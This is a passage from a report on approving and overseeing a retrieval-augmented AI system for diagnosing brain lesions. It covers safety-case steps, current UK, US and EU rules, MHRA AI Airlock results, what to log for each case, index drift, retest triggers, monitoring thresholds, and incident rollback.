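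The claim is that the search will contribute to at most one severe injury in ten years when neuroradiologists use the system in this way. If there are 100 such patients a year and clinicians stop half of the severe errors, as in the earlier example, meeting this limit means at most 2 severe harmful flips per 1,000 patients.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
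| The literature cannot move the lesion box | In all 200 tests, the localisation call contained the scan and no literature, and the boxes were the same with the search on and off | Literature in that call, or boxes that change more than they do between identical runs |
| The search hardly ever replaces a right diagnosis with a dangerous error | 3 severe harmful flips in 200 patients | An upper confidence bound above 2 in 1,000 |
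| Clinicians stop at least half of the severe errors | A reader test on the hospital's own outputs | A lower confidence bound below 50% |
| The system in use is the one that the team tested | Version records and regular checks of the search results | An untested change to the model, index, ranking or prompt |

The second step fails because the observed rate is 1.5%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3.8%, which is above the limit of 0.2%. If the hospital's patients resemble the test set, the search would contribute to 100 × 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.75 severe injuries a year, or seven or eight in ten years. Better checking by clinicians could make the claim hold only if it stopped 93% of the severe errors.

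### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Approve | Every step holds, for typical and atypical patients |
| Approve for diagnosis only | Diagnosis meets its limits, localisation does not, and the software can withhold the box |
| Require changes | A step fails, but the team has a specific fix that it can test |
| Refuse | No credible fix exists, or the hospital could not detect the failure in use |

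Approval for diagnosis only would suit a system like the one in the MELAS case, if its diagnoses were safe enough. The developer would have to remove the box from the screen and from any exported file, because a restriction in the manual would not stop a busy doctor from looking at the box. But doctors would then lose a possible warning, since a box in the wrong place can alert them that the model has misread the scan.

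In this example the diagnosis itself fails, so the approver should require changes. One option is a rule that the final list must include every urgent diagnosis the model listed before the search. If lymphoma was on that earlier list, the search could no longer remove it. The rule would make the final list longer, so the team would have to repeat the reader test as well.

Even if a fix worked, this hospital would struggle to prove it, because it would need 15 years to see the 1,500 or so patients that the limit requires. Several hospitals could instead run the system on current patients and store its answers without showing them to the treating doctors. Their combined results could provide the evidence without exposing patients to the risk.

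### What current rules require

None of the main rules includes a test for whether accurate retrieved text misleads a model about the patient. Some require, and others only recommend, risk management or records that an approver can use to check for this.

#### United Kingdom

England has two clinical risk management standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must run a proportionate risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. As evidence for DCB0129, NHS England expects a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log (*Clinical Safety*).

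Official pages differ on how binding the standards are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance "legally required". The national review states more precisely that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, meaning they must take them into account. Parliament has since changed the underlying law to "must comply" and allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use those powers, and a consultation on the revisions closed on 11 September 2026.

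The current versions date from 2018, before researchers coined the term retrieval-augmented generation. NHS England acknowledges that these versions do not adequately address the risks of AI, and its focus groups also wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after deployment.

Software that diagnoses disease from scans is a medical device, so its manufacturer must comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The device's benefits must outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Now that Alim and colleagues have described how a search can worsen localisation, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that this risk was unforeseeable.

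Manufacturers commonly manage these risks with ISO 14971, an international standard rather than a law. It covers everything from identifying hazards to checking the remaining risk once the device is in use. In its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) considers the standard a sound foundation but finds no consensus on how to apply it to hallucination, answers that vary between runs, or performance that drifts over time.

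#### United States

*Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 29 January 2026, explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. The guidance is not binding, but the statute it interprets is. Under that statute, software that analyses a medical image for a medical purpose remains a device. A system like GAZE is therefore a device even if it only ranks possible diagnoses and draws no box on the image.

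The FDA might never review some text-only systems, even though they could shift a diagnosis toward the common pattern. The agency's examples of software that can fall outside the definition of a medical device include programs that match a patient's information to peer-reviewed literature. A system that worked from a radiologist's written findings, as RADAR does, might also fall outside the definition if it met the other criteria.

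One of those criteria is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. To meet it, the FDA recommends identifying the sources, including the date or version of a guideline, and flagging any missing patient information. This helps with an outdated source, but is a weak safeguard when the retrieved literature has shifted the system's answer, because the sources then support that answer. The FDA recognises that people over-rely on automated suggestions, particularly under time pressure, so software for urgent decisions fails this criterion. A system that locates acute strokes from a patient's signs would therefore not be exempt.

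#### European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for the other main group of high-risk uses.

Once the duties apply, *Article 12* will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. The article does not mention retrieved documents. It specifies log contents in detail only for one category of biometric system, so the developer of a medical system has to decide which events are relevant.

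Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. That minimum is too short for this hazard. If doctors need a year of follow-up to confirm multiple sclerosis, a provider that deleted its logs after six months could not trace an error discovered at the end of that year.

The duty may also change before it takes effect. The Digital Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit several requirements, including logging, where medical device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the Commission has also proposed revising the device rules to make them the main framework for medical AI.

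Systems already on the market on the start date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A hospital should ask its supplier whether a new search method or literature index would count as a significant change.

### What the AI Airlock found about retrieval

The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA and developers test medical AI against current regulations. Its pilot included SmartGuideline, a tool from AutoMedica that answers doctors' questions from British guidelines and drug information. In the main test, doctors asked either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o questions drawn from those sources, without knowing which system they were using. Human evaluators then checked 436 answers from each system.

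| Result | SmartGuideline | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 0 (0%) | 23 (5.3%) |
| No usable answer | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

This is good evidence that retrieval reduces invented content when the answer is in the collection. With no hallucinations in 436 answers, the true rate is probably below 0.7%. But 12 of ChatGPT's 23 faulty answers contained broadly correct information that did not match the source material, so part of the advantage is closer agreement with the sources rather than greater medical accuracy.

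An earlier version of SmartGuideline also produced no hallucinations, but it failed to answer 8.5% of 413 questions. The later version was still sensitive to wording. It answered a question about "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers, but not one that asked for the "referral criteria".

MHRA recommends that official guidance encourage retrieval as a safety measure. This is the closest any of these documents comes to addressing retrieval directly, but it covers retrieval only as a control for hallucination, not as a hazard. The report is not formal guidance, and Alim and colleagues note that SmartGuideline's use differs from theirs.

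The difference matters because SmartGuideline's test used the guideline as its reference standard, so an answer that followed the right passage counted as correct. A shifted answer also follows its sources but is wrong for the patient. The Airlock test had no scans or lesion boxes, so it could not have detected this error.

The AutoMedica report's risk scores also do not transfer to diagnosis. The test counted an omission only when the system gave no usable answer, and the report gave omissions the lowest severity score because a blank answer offers nothing to act on. A list of diagnoses that leaves out lymphoma is much more dangerous than a blank answer, because the doctor may not realise anything is missing.

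The repeatability test has a similar limitation. AutoMedica submitted 1,000 questions ten times each, and two measures of how similar the answers were in meaning averaged 94% and 97%. Two long reports could score highly on such measures even if one named lymphoma and the other multiple sclerosis. An approver given results like these by a supplier should still ask for figures on harmful flips and localisation.

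MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the programme's second phase, which covered seven technologies, including AI for clinical notes, and ended in March 2026. Applications for a third phase are open, and academics can now apply as well as manufacturers, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*. A test of how retrieved literature affects the boxes a system draws around lesions would suit this phase.

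### What to log for each case

The log should let an investigator reconstruct what the model received and rerun the case with one thing changed.

| Record | What it allows the investigator to check |
|---|---|
| The query, and whether a person or the model wrote it | Whether it left out a finding or already contained a guess at the diagnosis |
| Each document's identifier and version, with the exact text given to the model | Whether the text named another site or left out an exception |
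| The order of the documents | Whether shuffling them changes the answer |
| The full input to each call, including the scan | Whether the program had dropped the image |
| Versions of the model, prompt, index and ranking method | Whether a change in results followed a change in the system |
| Diagnoses and box before and after the search | Which answers flipped |
| The clinician's first reading, what the screen showed and the final decision | Whether the clinician caught the error |
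| The later confirmed diagnosis and site | Whether each change was helpful or harmful |

A document's identifier is not enough to show what the model read, because a publisher can correct an abstract and the program may have shortened it. Getting the system's answer before the search usually takes one extra model call per patient. Without that answer, the team would know how often the system is wrong in use but not how often the search made it wrong.

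Without the records about clinicians, which developers may be tempted to leave out, a log cannot show whether the radiologist moved the box back. Alim and colleagues say that GAZE's records of tool use support the kind of record-keeping that Article 12 describes. However, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of system events such as inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and supervise it. This is an argument about how to interpret the law, not a ruling, but it applies to this hazard.

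The log will contain patient data, so the hospital has to restrict access and set a retention period that covers the follow-up. It also has to keep names and other identifying details out of any query sent to an outside database.

### How a new index can change the answer

The retrieved abstracts are part of the model's input, so new literature can change an answer even when the model stays the same. Suppose the search returns ten abstracts and the only one on lymphoma ranks tenth. If two newly published papers on multiple sclerosis match the query better, the lymphoma abstract falls to twelfth and the model no longer receives it.

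Adding new papers can also change how old ones rank. When a term becomes more common in the collection, keyword search gives it less weight, and documents that ranked highly because of it move down. Retractions, corrected abstracts and changes to subject headings can have similar effects.

The hospital can prevent unannounced changes by having the system search a fixed copy of the index, and replacing that copy only after a test, perhaps every three months. But the system will miss papers added since the last update. Someone should also be able to remove a retracted paper without waiting for the next one.

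If the system searches PubMed live, the hospital cannot freeze the index, but it can monitor the results for changes. Each week, a program could rerun 50 saved queries and compare the first ten documents for each with those from the approved version. It could alert the team if more than a tenth of the documents have changed, or if an urgent disease has disappeared from the results for any case. These limits are illustrative, and the team should set its own from the normal variation it measures before release.

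### When to retest

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update by the supplier under the same name | All comparison runs, for diagnosis and location |
| New index, or an alert from the saved queries | The saved queries, then the runs with retrieval if the results differ |
| New ranking method or number of documents | The runs with retrieval |
| New prompt or instructions for writing queries | All comparison runs |
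| New display | The reader test |

Each retest should score typical and atypical patients separately. The team should repeat the full test on a schedule, in case a supplier has made an unannounced change. The contract should require notice of such changes and allow the hospital to stay on the approved version while it tests the new one.

### Monitoring live cases

Monitoring needs to cover both a random sample of patients and suspicious cases. Suspicious cases include those where the system changed its diagnosis after searching the literature, the system dropped an urgent alternative diagnosis, or the clinician overruled the system. Reviewing these cases finds errors efficiently, but only the random sample can give an unbiased error rate. A hospital with 100 relevant patients a year can review them all.

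Some failures are visible before anyone confirms a diagnosis. In another Airlock project, the company Newton's Tree monitored the use of a medical AI product at two hospitals, covering 180 reports, and found a pattern of over-reliance at one of them. MHRA lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and level of experience as contributing factors. For a retrieval system, a sudden increase in the share of diagnoses that change after the search would be a similar early warning, though it would not show whether the changes were harmful.

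The team compares each of the system's answers with the diagnosis that doctors later confirm. Tissue results may confirm a diagnosis within days, while other diseases need months of follow-up. The team should follow every patient in the sample for a fixed period, not only those who return, because patients whose first diagnosis was wrong are more likely to come back. A diagnosis that doctors copied from the system's report does not count as confirmation.

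#### A worked threshold

Suppose the hospital has fixed its system, and the approved version turns 5% of initially right diagnoses into wrong ones. The team checks batches of 60 patients whose diagnosis was right before the search. It expects three of these diagnoses to become wrong in each batch, and investigates if seven or more do.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching seven at different true rates.

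| True harmful flip rate | Chance of seven or more in 60 |
|---|---|
| 5%, as approved | 3% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 15% | 82% |

The threshold rarely causes a false alarm and usually detects a tripling of the rate, but it would probably miss a doubling in a single batch. A threshold of six would be more sensitive, with a false alarm rate of 8%.

The larger problem is how long it takes to collect enough cases. If the system is right before the search for 70 of the hospital's 100 patients each year, collecting 60 such cases takes about ten months, plus the time to confirm each diagnosis. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their results would complete a batch in about a month and could expect one false alarm roughly every three years.

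The team should investigate every severe harmful flip immediately, rather than wait for a set number of harmful flips in a batch.

### Incidents and rollback

When a clinician suspects that the system has contributed to harm, the patient's care comes first. A doctor who did not rely on the system's answer should review the scan. The team then saves the logs before they can be deleted automatically, and decides whether to restrict or stop the system during the investigation.

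If an abstract or a faulty query caused the error, it may have affected other patients too. The team can search the logs for every patient whose input contained the same text or fault and review their reports. This review matters even if the system has been switched off, because that does not correct diagnoses already in patients' records.

In the UK, hospital staff and patients can report device problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, while manufacturers use the Manufacturer's Online Reporting Environment. Manufacturers must report serious incidents under the law on monitoring devices after sale. The MHRA finds that users and manufacturers underuse these channels. Staff may not recognise that retrieved literature caused an error, because a shifted diagnosis with good references can look like an ordinary clinical mistake. Hospitals should therefore tell staff to report near misses,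 such as a misplaced lesion box that a radiologist corrected, at least to their own safety team.

A rollback has to restore the approved model, prompt, ranking method and index together. Restoring the old model alone would not help if a new index had caused the errors. A live PubMed search has no earlier index to restore, and a supplier may have withdrawn the old model. In either case, the hospital needs another safe option, such as running the system without the search, provided it has already tested that version and found it acceptable.

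The team should practise the rollback before release and name someone who can order it at any hour. If the investigation confirms a cause, the team adds it to the hazard log and reruns the tests that should have caught it. The approver reviews the safety case again before the team puts the search back into use.
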